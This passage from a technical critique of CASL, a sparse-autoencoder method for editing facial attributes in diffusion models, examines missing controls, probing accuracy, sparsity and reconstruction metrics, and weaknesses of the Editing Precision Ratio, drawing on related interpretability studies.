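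How strongly a successful edit supports the hypothesis that a dimension represents smiling depends on how often editing an unrelated dimension would also produce a smile. Suppose that a true smile dimension passes this test 95% of the time and that we start by giving the hypothesis a 50% chance of being true. A success raises that probability to about 90% if unrelated dimensions pass 10% of the time, but only to about 54% if they pass 80% of the time. These figures are invented, and CASL includes no experiment that would indicate which case is closer to the truth.

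It is easy to construct an unrelated dimension that would pass an editing test. Suppose a dimension is equally active around the mouth in every face, smiling or not, so its activation contains no information about smiling. Its column can still learn the smile direction during training and act like a second offset confined to the mouth. Editing this dimension would make people smile without changing the background, so it would look like a clean, localised concept.

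The objection does not apply to the measurement, because a separate classifier, not CLIP, scores the edited faces, and the test faces come from a different part of the dataset. This is good evidence that the edit produces something people would label a smile, but it does not show whether the smile comes from the dimension or from the training of its column.

In fact, the edit may not change the dimension at all. If $r_j$ is the encoder row for dimension $j$, the edit changes the input to that dimension's ReLU by

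$$\alpha\, z_j\,(r_j \cdot w_j)$$

With $r_j = (1, 0)$ and $w_j = (0, 1)$, the dot product $r_j \cdot w_j$ is zero. The edit changes the activation, and may change other dimensions considerably, but it leaves the value of dimension $j$ unchanged. If the product is negative, an edit meant to amplify dimension $j$ lowers it instead. Running the encoder again on the edited activation would show how the dimensions changed. He et al. do not report this check.

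### When the signal and the effect have different sources

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how an edit can succeed by combining two unrelated parts of a network. Its toy network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden numbers $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output equals $x$. The first hidden number follows the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero. Only the third both follows the input and affects the output.

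Suppose we run the network on 1, but replace the part of its hidden activation that lies along $(1, 1, 0)$ with the corresponding part from a run on 5. The hidden activation changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input had been 5, even though the third number did not change. The edit takes its information from the first number and changes the output through the second, a pathway that is inactive in normal operation.

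The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in a task that depends on which of two names comes first in a sentence. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction inside one layer, and swapping values along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that does not reach later layers, the reduction was only 13.5%. Swapping the whole layer's activation slightly strengthened the preference. They found an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so a successful edit there is weak evidence of what the layer had learned.

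CASL separates these two parts by design, with the signal in $z_j$ and the effect in $w_j$. The parallel is imperfect because a CASL edit can also work by strengthening a pathway the model actually uses for smiles.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions at places that all the relevant information must pass through. The bottleneck of a U-Net does not qualify, despite its name, because skip connections carry information around it. The researchers also advise checking more than a direction's effect on the final output. In GPT-2 they found another direction that passed such checks, so their argument does not justify dismissing every successful edit.

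Some of the researchers behind the method that found these directions rejected the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) regard the results as facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. They applied the same diagnostic to the toy network's third hidden number, which carries the signal. Removing the part that does not feed into the output reduced the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so the diagnostic would reject the correct answer too. They also note that the GPT-2 direction changed the model's choice of name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything.

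The first point is a sound criticism of that diagnostic, but it is a weaker defense of CASL. Wu and colleagues defend swapping values between real inputs, arguing that an explanation should capture natural variation. CASL's edit instead multiplies a trained shift by up to 160 and copies no value from a smiling face.

### How far joint training answers the objection

CASL's defenders can reasonably answer the charge of circularity by pointing out that He and colleagues trained all 65,536 columns and the offset together, using a loss that didn't specifically favor one column producing a smile alone. The smile could have depended on a sum of many columns, each meaningless by itself. The largest column could also have been a correction to the offset, in which case editing with it might have changed the lighting or distorted the face. Editing with that column did produce a smile on new faces,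 which the training had not guaranteed.

This establishes something about the concept map, namely that its largest column points at least roughly in a smile direction. But such a result may be less surprising than it seems. Kwon and colleagues found that one constant shift makes many different faces smile, so the gradients at different positions and in different faces probably have much in common. In the extreme case, the gradient at position $n$ is a single shared vector $g$ times some number $a_n$. If the map starts at zero, the first step of plain gradient descent gives

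$$w_i = -\eta\,\Big(\sum_n a_n z_{n,i}\Big)\, g$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Every column then lies along the same line, and the columns differ only in length and possibly sign. Dimensions that are often active where a push would help get the longest ones. Real gradients vary and training takes many steps, so the columns will not stay parallel. Still, joint training may begin by copying the smile direction into thousands of columns, in which case many of them might work alone.

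Experiments on language models also suggest that a trained edit can succeed in many places. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthful answers in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Earlier researchers had picked the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true from false answers. Simple edits to those heads worked much better than edits to 16 random heads, which looked like strong evidence that the chosen heads were special.

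When Wang and Veitch then optimised the edits for each set of heads, the random sets often did as well as the chosen one, and nearly as well as retraining the whole model. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that each matched this performance alone. None of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already warned that a successful edit does not show that the edited component was necessary or the best choice.

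The lesson also applies here because $w_j$ is an optimised edit too. CASL's columns have, if anything, more freedom, since each can point anywhere in the 512 channels of the bottleneck, while an edit to one attention head is limited to that head's 128 numbers. However, Wang and Veitch optimised every set of heads separately, while CASL never trained a column to work alone, so the reply from joint training still partly holds. Truthfulness may also be spread more widely through a model than smiling is. How many other dimensions would work is therefore an empirical question.

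### Five missing controls

He and colleagues compare their edits with the reconstruction baseline and five other editing methods, and vary the edit strength and the number of edited dimensions. None of these comparisons separates what the dimension means from how its column was trained. The following five controls would help, but neither the paper nor the text of its supplement includes any of them.

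| Control | If the smile appears or persists | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Push along the decoder column | The autoencoder's own direction is enough for a smile | The learned column probably did the work |
| Use random dimensions | The top-ranked dimension is not special | The choice of dimension matters |
| Train the map on shuffled codes | The edit does not need the face's own code | The edit depends on what the code detects in each face |
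| Use an untrained autoencoder | Training the autoencoder was unnecessary for the edit | The learned code matters |
| Remove the dimension from smiling faces | The model does not need it, or has a backup | The model relies on it |

The decoder column is the most direct control. It would replace $z_j$ with a value $z^*$ from a smiling face and change the activation accordingly:

$$h' = h + (z^* - z_j)\,d_j$$

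where $d_j$ is the decoder column. Before generating any images, one could also calculate the cosine between $d_j$ and $w_j$, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Two random directions in 512 channels typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in size, so a value such as 0.8 would answer much of the circularity objection. A failure would be harder to interpret, since one decoder column might hold only a part of what smiling faces share. The way of writing the value matters too. When Che and Li used a method that matched the requested values more exactly, the score for their 147 verb dimensions fell from 0.95 to 0.80.

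Random dimensions are a fair comparison only if they are about as active in unsmiling faces as the top-ranked one, since the shift scales with the activation. Each also needs a newly trained column. Their existing columns are short, which is why CASL did not select them, and short columns alone could produce weak edits. The random heads in Wang and Veitch's first comparison had a similar disadvantage.

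For the shuffled control, each training face would get the code of another face. Renumbering the dimensions the same way for every face would accomplish nothing, since the map could learn the same columns in a different order. Because photographs in CelebA-HQ are cropped alike, another person's code would still show roughly where the mouth is, so a second version should shuffle the 64 positions as well. If the edit still produces a smile after the first shuffle but not the second, it depends on where the mouth is and little else about the face.

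An untrained autoencoder with random weights would have about half of its entries active, so the experimenters would have to lower its offsets until its codes were as sparse as the trained autoencoder's before comparing the two. This comparison is important because Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that even random structure can get high scores from automated methods for labelling features.

Removal is the only one of the five that tests whether the model relies on the dimension. It subtracts $z_j d_j$ from the activations of faces that already smile. CASL's edit with a negative strength can't replace it, because that only reverses the trained shift.

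If removing the dimension weakens the smile and leaves the rest of the face intact, that is strong evidence that the model relies on it to produce the smile. If the smile persists, the result is ambiguous. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of personas in language models, avoids removal because the models it examines hold the same information in several places and can recover what the experimenter deletes. A diffusion model could likewise recover a smile from other dimensions, from neighbouring positions or through the skip connections. In one of Che and Li's tests, copying in the natural value of a direction in Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 89% of the behaviour, but removing the direction eliminated only 7%.

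They therefore add a rescue test, which could also work on faces. The experimenter would disturb an earlier layer of the U-Net until the smile fades, then, with the disturbance still in place, restore only dimension $j$ to its original value at the bottleneck. If the smile returns, at least part of the disturbance's effect passed through that dimension. This test could reveal that the model relies on the dimension in cases where removing it does not. Restoring the value would again have to use the decoder column, because the learned column would bring back the original problem.

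## Whether the attribute can be read from the dimension

For five CelebA attributes, He and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked dimensions contain information about the attribute. This test largely avoids the circularity objection because it uses the concept map only to select dimensions and involves no edit.

### The classification test

For each attribute, He and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on the activations of the 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 top-ranked dimensions. A linear SVM multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a cut-off. With a single dimension, this is a threshold on one number. The data for each attribute came from 1,000 faces with it and 1,000 without, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers trained on 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%.

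| Accuracy (%) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 67.1 | 75.5 | 85.1 | 94.8 | 99.3 | 93.6 |
| Big Nose | 67.5 | 69.4 | 73.6 | 77.1 | 81.8 | 76.8 |
| Young | 65.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 | 79.7 | 85.5 | 82.6 |
| No Beard | 75.7 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 89.1 | 92.9 | 93.6 |
| Blond Hair | 67.7 | 75.0 | 84.3 | 88.3 | 93.8 | 92.1 |

He and colleagues also trained four ordinary image classifiers on about 160,000 CelebA photographs. For a rough comparison, the last column gives the best classifier result for each attribute, with equal weight for faces with and without the attribute.

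The CASL paper states that with 16 dimensions all the SVMs exceed 93%, but in its own table only Smiling and Blond Hair do. No Beard is just below 93%, while Young and Big Nose are well below it. The labels are part of the reason, since the image classifiers also do poorly on Young and Big Nose. Sixteen dimensions may contain most of the predictable information about such subjective labels.

The 99.3% for Smiling is surprisingly high. Some CelebA labels are wrong, yet a linear classifier with 16 inputs beats the best image network by almost six points. Perhaps the 2,000 faces were unusually clear cases. It is also unclear what He and colleagues counted as one example. A test set of a fifth of the faces would contain 400, so accuracy could change only in steps of 0.25 points, which rules out 67.1%. They may have counted each face at several of the 50 time steps they sampled, or averaged several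 runs. If they split the data by time step rather than by face, the same photograph could appear in both training and testing, although a classifier with so few inputs can't memorise many faces.

### One dimension or sixteen

The paper describes the accuracy of a single dimension as "vastly above" chance, but the dimension for Smiling misclassifies a third of the faces. I would expect fewer errors from a dimension that corresponds to the attribute.

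A rough calculation indicates how special the top dimension is. Suppose that its activations follow a bell curve among smiling faces and another of equal width among unsmiling ones, with averages $d$ standard deviations apart. If $n$ dimensions are equally informative and independent of one another within each group, the best achievable accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,d}{2}\right)$$

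where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 67.1% for one dimension gives $d \approx 0.89$, and 16 such dimensions would then reach about 96%. The actual figure is 99.3%. So the other 15 dimensions either contain at least as much information about smiling, on average, as the top one, or help to correct its errors. For the other four attributes, the formula predicts 94% or more and the actual figures are lower, which suggests that their lower-ranked dimensions are weaker or partly repeat the first. Real activations are not bell-shaped, so these are only approximate.

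This is poor evidence for a one-to-one match. It better supports He and colleagues' claim that the information lies in a "compact subset" of dimensions, since 16 out of 65,536 is very few. But their edits change only one dimension, because precision falls when they edit more.

An accuracy above 50% also doesn't show what the dimension responds to. The SVM works equally well whether the dimension is more or less active in smiling faces, and the paper does not report which is the case. The dimension could also track a different attribute that often occurs with the target. Suppose that 90% of blond faces and 50% of the others are women. A dimension that detects women perfectly and ignores hair would identify Blond Hair with 70% accuracy, better than the dimension that CASL selected. To rule this out, one could balance the other attributes too, or test whether the same dimension predicts their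 labels.

### The missing comparisons

The paper does not compare the selected dimensions with equally many random ones. Many dimensions probably respond to a smile a little, so 16 random ones might do much better than chance. The paper also does not train a linear classifier on the full bottleneck activation. If that classifier reached 82% for Big Nose, the 16 dimensions would contain nearly everything a linear method can find, whereas 95% would mean that much of the information is outside them.

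*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse features with an image encoder's original outputs and with random vectors. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a linear classifier reached 83.8% with sparse codes and 83.2% with the original outputs of the encoder DINOv2. With another encoder, ResNet, the sparse codes did slightly worse than the originals. Olson and colleagues also looked for features in DINOv2 that respond to practically every class in some category, such as whales, and to no others. They found 479 among 491,520 sparse features and only 6 among the same number of random vectors. Training clearly helped, but fewer than one sparse feature in a thousand met this standard.

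Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders on language models with either the encoder's or the decoder's directions frozen at random values, then picked the one dimension that best distinguished texts with a concept from texts without it. In one typical comparison, that dimension's accuracy was 70% with a fully trained autoencoder, 70% with a random decoder and 65% with a random encoder. They explain that among tens of thousands of dimensions, some will match a concept by chance.

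CASL is less vulnerable to this problem because it doesn't use the labels to rank dimensions. Its 67.1% for Smiling is therefore not the best of 65,536 attempts. But some other dimension might detect smiles much better than the one CASL edits. Ranking all the dimensions by accuracy on one set of faces, and testing the best on another, would show whether one does.

### Reconstruction and sparsity

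He and colleagues also treat the autoencoder's reconstruction quality and sparsity as indicators of interpretability. They measure reconstruction partly by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the rebuilt activation points in the same direction as the original. For sparsity they use the dimension activation ratio:

$$\text{activation ratio} = \frac{\text{number of dimensions with } \bar z_j > \tau}{K}$$

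Here $\bar z_j$ is the average activation of dimension $j$ over all inputs, $\tau$ is a threshold and $K$ is the number of dimensions. Multiplying the ratio by $K$ gives the approximate counts in the last column.

| Expansion factor | Mean squared error | Cosine similarity | Activation ratio | Dimensions above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.093 | 0.965 | 6.32% | 520 |
| 32 | 0.054 | 0.980 | 3.54% | 580 |
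| 64 | 0.032 | 0.988 | 1.87% | 610 |
| 128 | 0.019 | 0.993 | 1.08% | 710 |
| 256 | 0.009 | 0.996 | 0.70% | 920 |
| 512 | 0.006 | 0.998 | 0.39% | 1,020 |

The ratio of 1.08% is the share of dimensions whose average over all inputs exceeds the threshold, not the share active in a typical face. A dimension that is never active therefore counts towards sparsity just as much as one that is active only in the right faces. With the threshold of 0.01 that the paper gives for its tests on FFHQ, a code in which every dimension always had the value 0.009 would score a perfect 0%, although it would not be sparse at all.

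The counts make the ratio less impressive. From the smallest autoencoder to the largest, the number of dimensions grows 32-fold, but the number above the threshold only doubles. Most of the added dimensions must be rarely active, weakly active or dead (never active). In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 65,536 dimensions on an image encoder. They report in the appendix that two common designs left 81% and 87% of the dimensions dead, while a design meant to prevent this left only four dead dimensions. The paper by He and colleagues uses yet another design and does not report how many dimensions are dead.

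A cosine similarity of 0.993 is also easier to reach than it sounds. If all activations share a large common part, guessing that part every time gives a similarity close to 1. For example, if the common part has length 10 and each activation differs from it by 1 at a right angle, this guess scores 0.995. Cosine similarity also ignores errors in length. With the default penalty weight, the squared error on FFHQ was 0.369, about 19 times as high as on CelebA-HQ, but the cosine similarity was 0.986.

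Even an excellent reconstruction would not show that the dimensions have meanings, because many different sets of directions can rebuild the same activations. Korznikov and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Smiling is common in portraits, so autoencoders may be more likely to recover it than rarer attributes.

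On real language-model activations, they also tried decoder directions that had to stay near their random starting points. These nearly matched full training on explained variance (0.79 against 0.85) and automated interpretability scores (0.87 against 0.90). This control is lenient, since each direction could still move by up to 37 degrees. With completely frozen decoder directions, explained variance fell to 0.58.

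In image autoencoders, the dimensions that help reconstruction most may be hard to interpret. Kulkarni and colleagues set each dimension to zero in turn and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. On average, it grew several times more for dimensions with low interpretability scores than for those with high scores.

### Reading and steering come apart

A dimension that reliably detects an attribute may still be a poor way to produce it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored these two roles separately for sparse features in two Gemma 2 language models. For each feature, they listed the 20 words that its decoder column most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating words that appear on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the list's top word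 in a neutral sentence.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of nearly zero. Amplifying it had no useful effect at moderate strengths and made the model repeat "school" at high ones. Another feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write fluently about hair. Input scores were generally high in early layers and output scores in late ones, and both were low in the middle layers.

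Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores improves steering two- to threefold over the results of an earlier benchmark. Compared with their own rerun without the filter, the gain varied a lot between layers, with the steering score rising from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another.

Other studies of language models have also found only a weak link between interpretability and usefulness for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared 90 autoencoders and found a rank correlation of 0.298 between the two, which means that the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The correlation vanished when they considered only the features with the strongest effects on the output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated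 Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that choosing features by their statistical link to a behaviour is suboptimal for steering.

Kulkarni and colleagues' evidence is closer to CASL because it concerns images. They trained an autoencoder on CLIP's image encoder and gave each of the autoencoder's 65,536 dimensions two scores. For the interpretability score, they recorded how active the dimension was across a large set of images and compared this pattern with how well CLIP matched the same images to each of 1,197 concepts. They labeled the dimension with the best-matching concept and used the closeness of that match as the score.

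To measure steerability, they gave a blank white image to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and set the dimension to a high value. They then asked what the image showed and measured how close LLaVA's one-word answer was in meaning to the dimension's label. Raising the dimension labeled "dishwasher" produced the answer "Dishwasher", but raising the one labeled "file cabinet" produced "Fax".

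Only 18.84% of the dimensions scored above average on both measures. This share depends heavily on the cut-off, rising to 29.14% if the steerability threshold is the average score of the encoder's ordinary neurons. Interpretability was a weak predictor of steerability, since 49% of the interpretable dimensions were steerable, compared with 41% of the others.

In the appendix, Kulkarni and colleagues repeat the analysis with UnCLIP, a diffusion model that generates images from CLIP's encoding of a picture. This time they measure steerability by comparing the steered image with the 16 images that activate the dimension most. They find the reverse relation, in which 45% of interpretable dimensions are steerable, compared with 58% of the others. They intervene in the image encoder, not in the diffusion model's U-Net, so the percentages may not apply to h-space.

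Some concepts also had no dimension. The autoencoder covered 96.3% of the 1,197 concepts but only 55.3% of a larger set related to its training images, even though a concept had to be the best match for only one dimension to count as covered. This matters for CASL because its ranking always produces a top dimension, even when the autoencoder has no dimension for the attribute.

Kulkarni and colleagues respond by changing the autoencoder. Their concept bottleneck SAE keeps the roughly 30,000 dimensions with the best combined scores and adds new ones for concepts those dimensions lack. They train each new dimension's encoder to match CLIP's prediction of whether the concept is present, and its decoder so that the encoder can detect the concept again in the reconstructed activation. CASL, by contrast, leaves the encoder unchanged and learns only how to edit.

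With LLaVA, average interpretability rose from 0.154 to 0.244 and one measure of steerability rose from 0.198 to 0.261. Some of this improvement comes from removing the lowest-scoring dimensions. The new dimensions were easier to interpret than the retained ones (0.323 against 0.238) but slightly worse at steering (0.231 against 0.263), so even with direct training for both properties, the more interpretable group was not the more steerable one.

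CASL's edit formula adds to the conflict between reading and steering because it cannot start a response that is absent. A perfect smile detector would be inactive on an unsmiling face, so the edit could not use it to add a smile. This may be one reason the top-ranked dimensions are only modest detectors. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this conflict in diffusion transformers, a newer type of image generator. They identify what a feature represents from the image patches that activate it most, then test separately whether pushing along its decoder direction changes the picture.

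## How the intended change and the side effects are measured

An edit that adds a smile shows that a dimension is specific to Smiling only if the rest of the face stays the same. To measure both the smile and any other changes to the face, He and colleagues use their own score, the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR), and three standard measures. All four use other neural networks to assess the pictures, so their results are only as reliable as those networks.

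### The Editing Precision Ratio

EPR uses a classifier trained on CelebA's labels. For each label, the classifier outputs a logit $l$, which corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-l})$ that the attribute is present. The logit is positive when this probability is above 50%. He and colleagues use logits because probabilities change little near 0 and 1. For example, a rise in the logit from 4 to 6 raises the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%.

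The first step takes $N$ photographs $x_i$ and their edited versions $x_i'$ and averages the absolute change in the target attribute's logit:

$$\Delta_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|f_{\text{target}}(x_i') - f_{\text{target}}(x_i)\big|$$

The second does the same for each of the $L$ non-target attributes and averages the results:

$$\Delta_{\text{non-target}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|f_j(x_i') - f_j(x_i)\big|$$

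EPR is the first number divided by the second:

$$\text{EPR} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{non-target}} + \varepsilon}$$

The constant $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ only prevents division by zero. Every label except the target counts as non-target, so CelebA's 40 labels give $L = 39$.

Here is an invented example with two faces and two non-target attributes:

| Logit before → after | Face 1 | Face 2 | Mean absolute change |
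|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling (target) | −3 → 2 | −1 → 2 | 4 |
| Young | 1.0 → 0.4 | 2.0 → 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Eyeglasses | −5.0 → −4.2 | −6.0 → −5.6 | 0.6 |

The average non-target change is 0.5, so EPR is 4 / 0.5 = 8. An edit that moved every score equally would have an EPR of 1, which indicates no precision.

The formula gives one number for a whole set of images, but He and colleagues report each EPR with a ± spread and do not explain how they obtained it. If they computed a ratio for each face and averaged the ratios, the example would give ratios of 7.1 and 10, with a mean of 8.6. A few faces whose other attributes barely changed could then dominate the mean.

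### What a high ratio can hide

EPR ignores the direction of a change. If the edit in the example had lowered the Smiling scores by 5 and 3, EPR would still be 8, even though the edit did the opposite of what was intended. Ignoring the sign is convenient for beards, because CelebA only has a No Beard label and adding a beard should lower that score. But EPR alone can't show whether the edit worked, and reporting the signed change as well would take no extra effort.

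Logits for different attributes also lie on different scales. If annotators would label a face Big Nose 80% of the time, a well-calibrated classifier outputs a logit of about 1.4. Annotators agree more easily on Eyeglasses, so the probability may be 99.9%, which corresponds to a logit of 6.9. Suppose one edit moves Big Nose from −1.4 to 1.4, another moves Eyeglasses from −6.9 to 6.9, and both move the other attributes by 0.5 on average. The first edit gets an EPR of 5.6 and the second 27.6, although each turned a typical face without the attribute into a typical face with it. EPRs for different target attributes are therefore not comparable. Comparing two methods on the same target is fairer, but attributes with widely spread logits still have more influence on the measured side effects.

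Averaging over attributes can hide a large change in one of them. If an edit moves the target score by 1, one of the 39 other scores by 3.9, and the rest not at all, the average side effect is 0.1 and EPR is 10. An edit that moves all 39 by a barely noticeable 0.1 gets the same EPR, even though the first edit might have turned every smiling woman into a smiling man. Averaging over faces can similarly hide a large change in one face. With the 32 test images that He and colleagues use per attribute, an edit could move every non-target score by 3.2 on one face, leave the other 31 faces unchanged, and still have an average side effect of 0.1.

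EPR also depends on the strength of the edit because it compares the edited picture with the original photograph, and so includes the drift from inversion and regeneration. Suppose an edit alone moves the target by 4 and the others by 0.4, and drift adds 0.3 to each change. EPR is then 4.3 / 0.7, or about 6.1, rather than 10. Doubling the edit gives 8.3 / 1.1, or about 7.5, so the stronger edit looks more precise although the ratio for the edit alone is still 10. Measuring changes from the unedited regeneration would remove this effect.

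### Attribute dependency, an earlier measure

Researchers had already solved several of these problems for generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator that produces a picture in a single pass. *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) introduced a measure called attribute dependency to compare ways of editing faces made by the GAN StyleGAN2. It divides each attribute's logit change $\Delta l_i$ by $\sigma(l_i)$, the standard deviation of that logit over 500,000 generated images:

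$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \neq t}\frac{|\Delta l_i|}{\sigma(l_i)}\right], \qquad \text{max-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i \neq t}\frac{|\Delta l_i|}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the target, $k$ is the number of other attributes and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. The paper prints the formulas without absolute-value bars, but then a rise in one attribute would cancel a fall in another.

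In the two-face example, suppose the standard deviation is 2 for Young and 6 for Eyeglasses. The mean-AD is then 0.15 and the max-AD is 0.2. Eyeglasses has the larger change in logits, but Young changes more relative to its usual variation. The max-AD is also higher when the side effects are concentrated in one attribute. If all the standard deviations are 1, it is 3.9 for the edit that changes one attribute heavily and 0.1 for the edit that changes all of them slightly.

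*StyleSpace Analysis* compares methods at the same amount of target change. For each image, it searches for the edit strength that moves the target logit by a set amount, such as half a standard deviation, to within 5% of a standard deviation. It then plots side effects against the size of the target change. He et al. instead choose CASL's strengths by eye and run the other methods in their standard configurations, so a difference in EPR may partly reflect how strongly each method edited the images.

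*StyleSpace Analysis* also includes a control with no edit, in which only small random details of hair, skin and background change. The classifiers' logits still change a little, which shows how much of a measured side effect could be noise. CASL's reconstruction baseline has a similar purpose, though it also includes real inversion errors.

### CLIP-Score, LPIPS and ArcFace similarity

CLIP-Score measures how well the edited picture fits a description of the target attribute. It is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the picture and its vector for the text:

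$$\text{CLIP-Score} = \frac{v_{\text{image}} \cdot v_{\text{text}}}{\lVert v_{\text{image}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{text}}\rVert}$$

The values are low even for good matches. For Smiling, He and colleagues report 0.126 for unedited regenerations and 0.204 for the best method.

CLIP-Score does not use the original photograph, so an edit can score well even if it replaces the person entirely. MasaCtrl, a text-driven editor, had the highest CLIP-Score for Smiling but changed the person considerably. Its average identity similarity was only 0.193, compared with 0.943 for images regenerated without an edit.

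CLIP-Score is also not an independent test of CASL, because CLIP supplied the training signal for the concept map. If training added make-up or a younger appearance because CLIP associates them with "smiling face", those changes can also raise the CLIP-Score. Asyrp, which was also trained with CLIP, has the same advantage.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures how different two pictures look. It passes both through a network trained to recognise objects and computes the distance between the network's internal activations for each. Lower values mean less change. LPIPS can detect changes to the background or clothing, which CelebA's labels mostly omit, but it can't separate the intended change from the rest. An edit that does nothing therefore gets the best possible score, and a perfect blond hair edit will probably score worse than a perfect smile edit because hair covers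 more of the picture.

ArcFace similarity measures whether the edited picture still shows the same person. ArcFace is a face-recognition network that turns each face into 512 numbers, and the score is the cosine similarity between the numbers for the original and the edited face. Because the network has to match photographs of one person taken on different days, it learns to ignore much of what changes between them. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, used a similarity of at least 0.9 to search for duplicate photographs in CelebA. One pair they found shows the same person with a closed mouth in one photograph and an open mouth in the other. A high ArcFace score therefore does not rule out a change of expression, and it may not rule out new make-up or glasses. Editing an attribute such as Young may unavoidably lower the score.

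He and colleagues exclude pairs in which the software finds no face. This is common practice, but it removes the worst failures from the average. An edit that destroys one face in ten and preserves the others well would get a good score.

The paper compared EPR with ratings from ten people, who scored edited images from 1 to 10 on how well they matched the target description and how well they preserved identity. It describes the trends as "largely aligned" with EPR. This supports EPR as a rough guide to which edits look good, but it can't validate the 39-attribute average in the denominator, because the participants did not rate the other attributes.

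### Which attributes should stay the same

EPR counts changes in High Cheekbones and Mouth Slightly Open as side effects of a smile, just like a change in Eyeglasses, even though a real smile lifts the cheeks and often opens the mouth.

This can give a worse smile a higher EPR. Suppose an edit moves Smiling by 5, High Cheekbones and Mouth Slightly Open by 3 each, and the other 37 attributes by 0.2 each. The average side effect is 0.34, and the EPR is 14.6. Suppose another edit also moves Smiling by 5 but produces a stiff, closed mouth and flat cheeks, so that each of the 39 other attributes moves by only 0.2. Its EPR is 25.

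Some CelebA labels are linked by definition, and EPR penalises an edit that correctly changes them together. A goatee is a kind of beard, so adding one should change both Goatee and No Beard. Similarly, hair that becomes blond usually stops being brown or black, and each of these colours has its own label.

Other links between attributes exist only in the data. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Belkin and Wang, 2026) reports that 97% of the blond samples are female and that blond men make up only 1% of the CelebA training data. Blond hair doesn't require a feminine face, so an edit that adds both has a real side effect. This side effect is among the most important to detect when testing what a dimension represents, because the dimension might stand for "blond woman" rather than Blond Hair. Yet EPR gives the Male label a weight of only 1/39.

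The correlation between two labels doesn't show why they are linked. Park and He (2026) computed the correlations between the labels of all 202,599 images in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*. Smiling and High Cheekbones correlate at 0.683, at least partly because of anatomy, while Wearing Lipstick and Male correlate more strongly, at −0.789, because of custom. Young and Smiling are approximately uncorrelated, so a correlation between these labels wouldn't explain why a smile edit also makes people look younger. Deeper lines around the mouth could still make a smiling person look older.

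One could instead expect an edit to reproduce the correlations in the data. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) proposes a way to measure this for methods that alter a picture until a classifier's prediction changes. Earlier work counted how many attributes changed and treated fewer as better. According to the paper, this penalises a method for revealing real correlations that the classifier may rely on. Its Correlation Difference metric compares each attribute's correlation with the target in the labels to the same correlation in the changes caused by the edits, then sums the gaps over all attributes.

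The comparison depended heavily on the measure. For Smiling, the paper's own method, DiME, changed 3.72 attributes on average, compared with 4.63 for an earlier method, DiVE, but their Correlation Differences were almost the same, at 2.30 and 2.36. Correlation Difference would not suit CASL, which aims to isolate a concept, because it is designed to expose the correlations a classifier has learned. An edit would therefore score better if it made blond people female.

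A better standard for CASL would be the change that usually accompanies the attribute in the same person. CelebA has about 20 photographs per celebrity, so one could compare smiling and unsmiling pictures of the same people and estimate $b_i$, the usual change in attribute $i$ for each unit of change in Smiling. The side effect would then be

$$\big|\Delta l_i - b_i\,\Delta l_{\text{Smiling}}\big|$$

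This would permit raised cheeks in proportion to the smile and penalise cheeks that stay flat. It would also separate most physical links from correlations across the population. When a woman dyes her hair blond, her Male label stays the same, so the expected change for that pair would be close to zero. Some correlations would remain, because people may smile more at events where they also wear make-up.

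### How reliable the classifiers are

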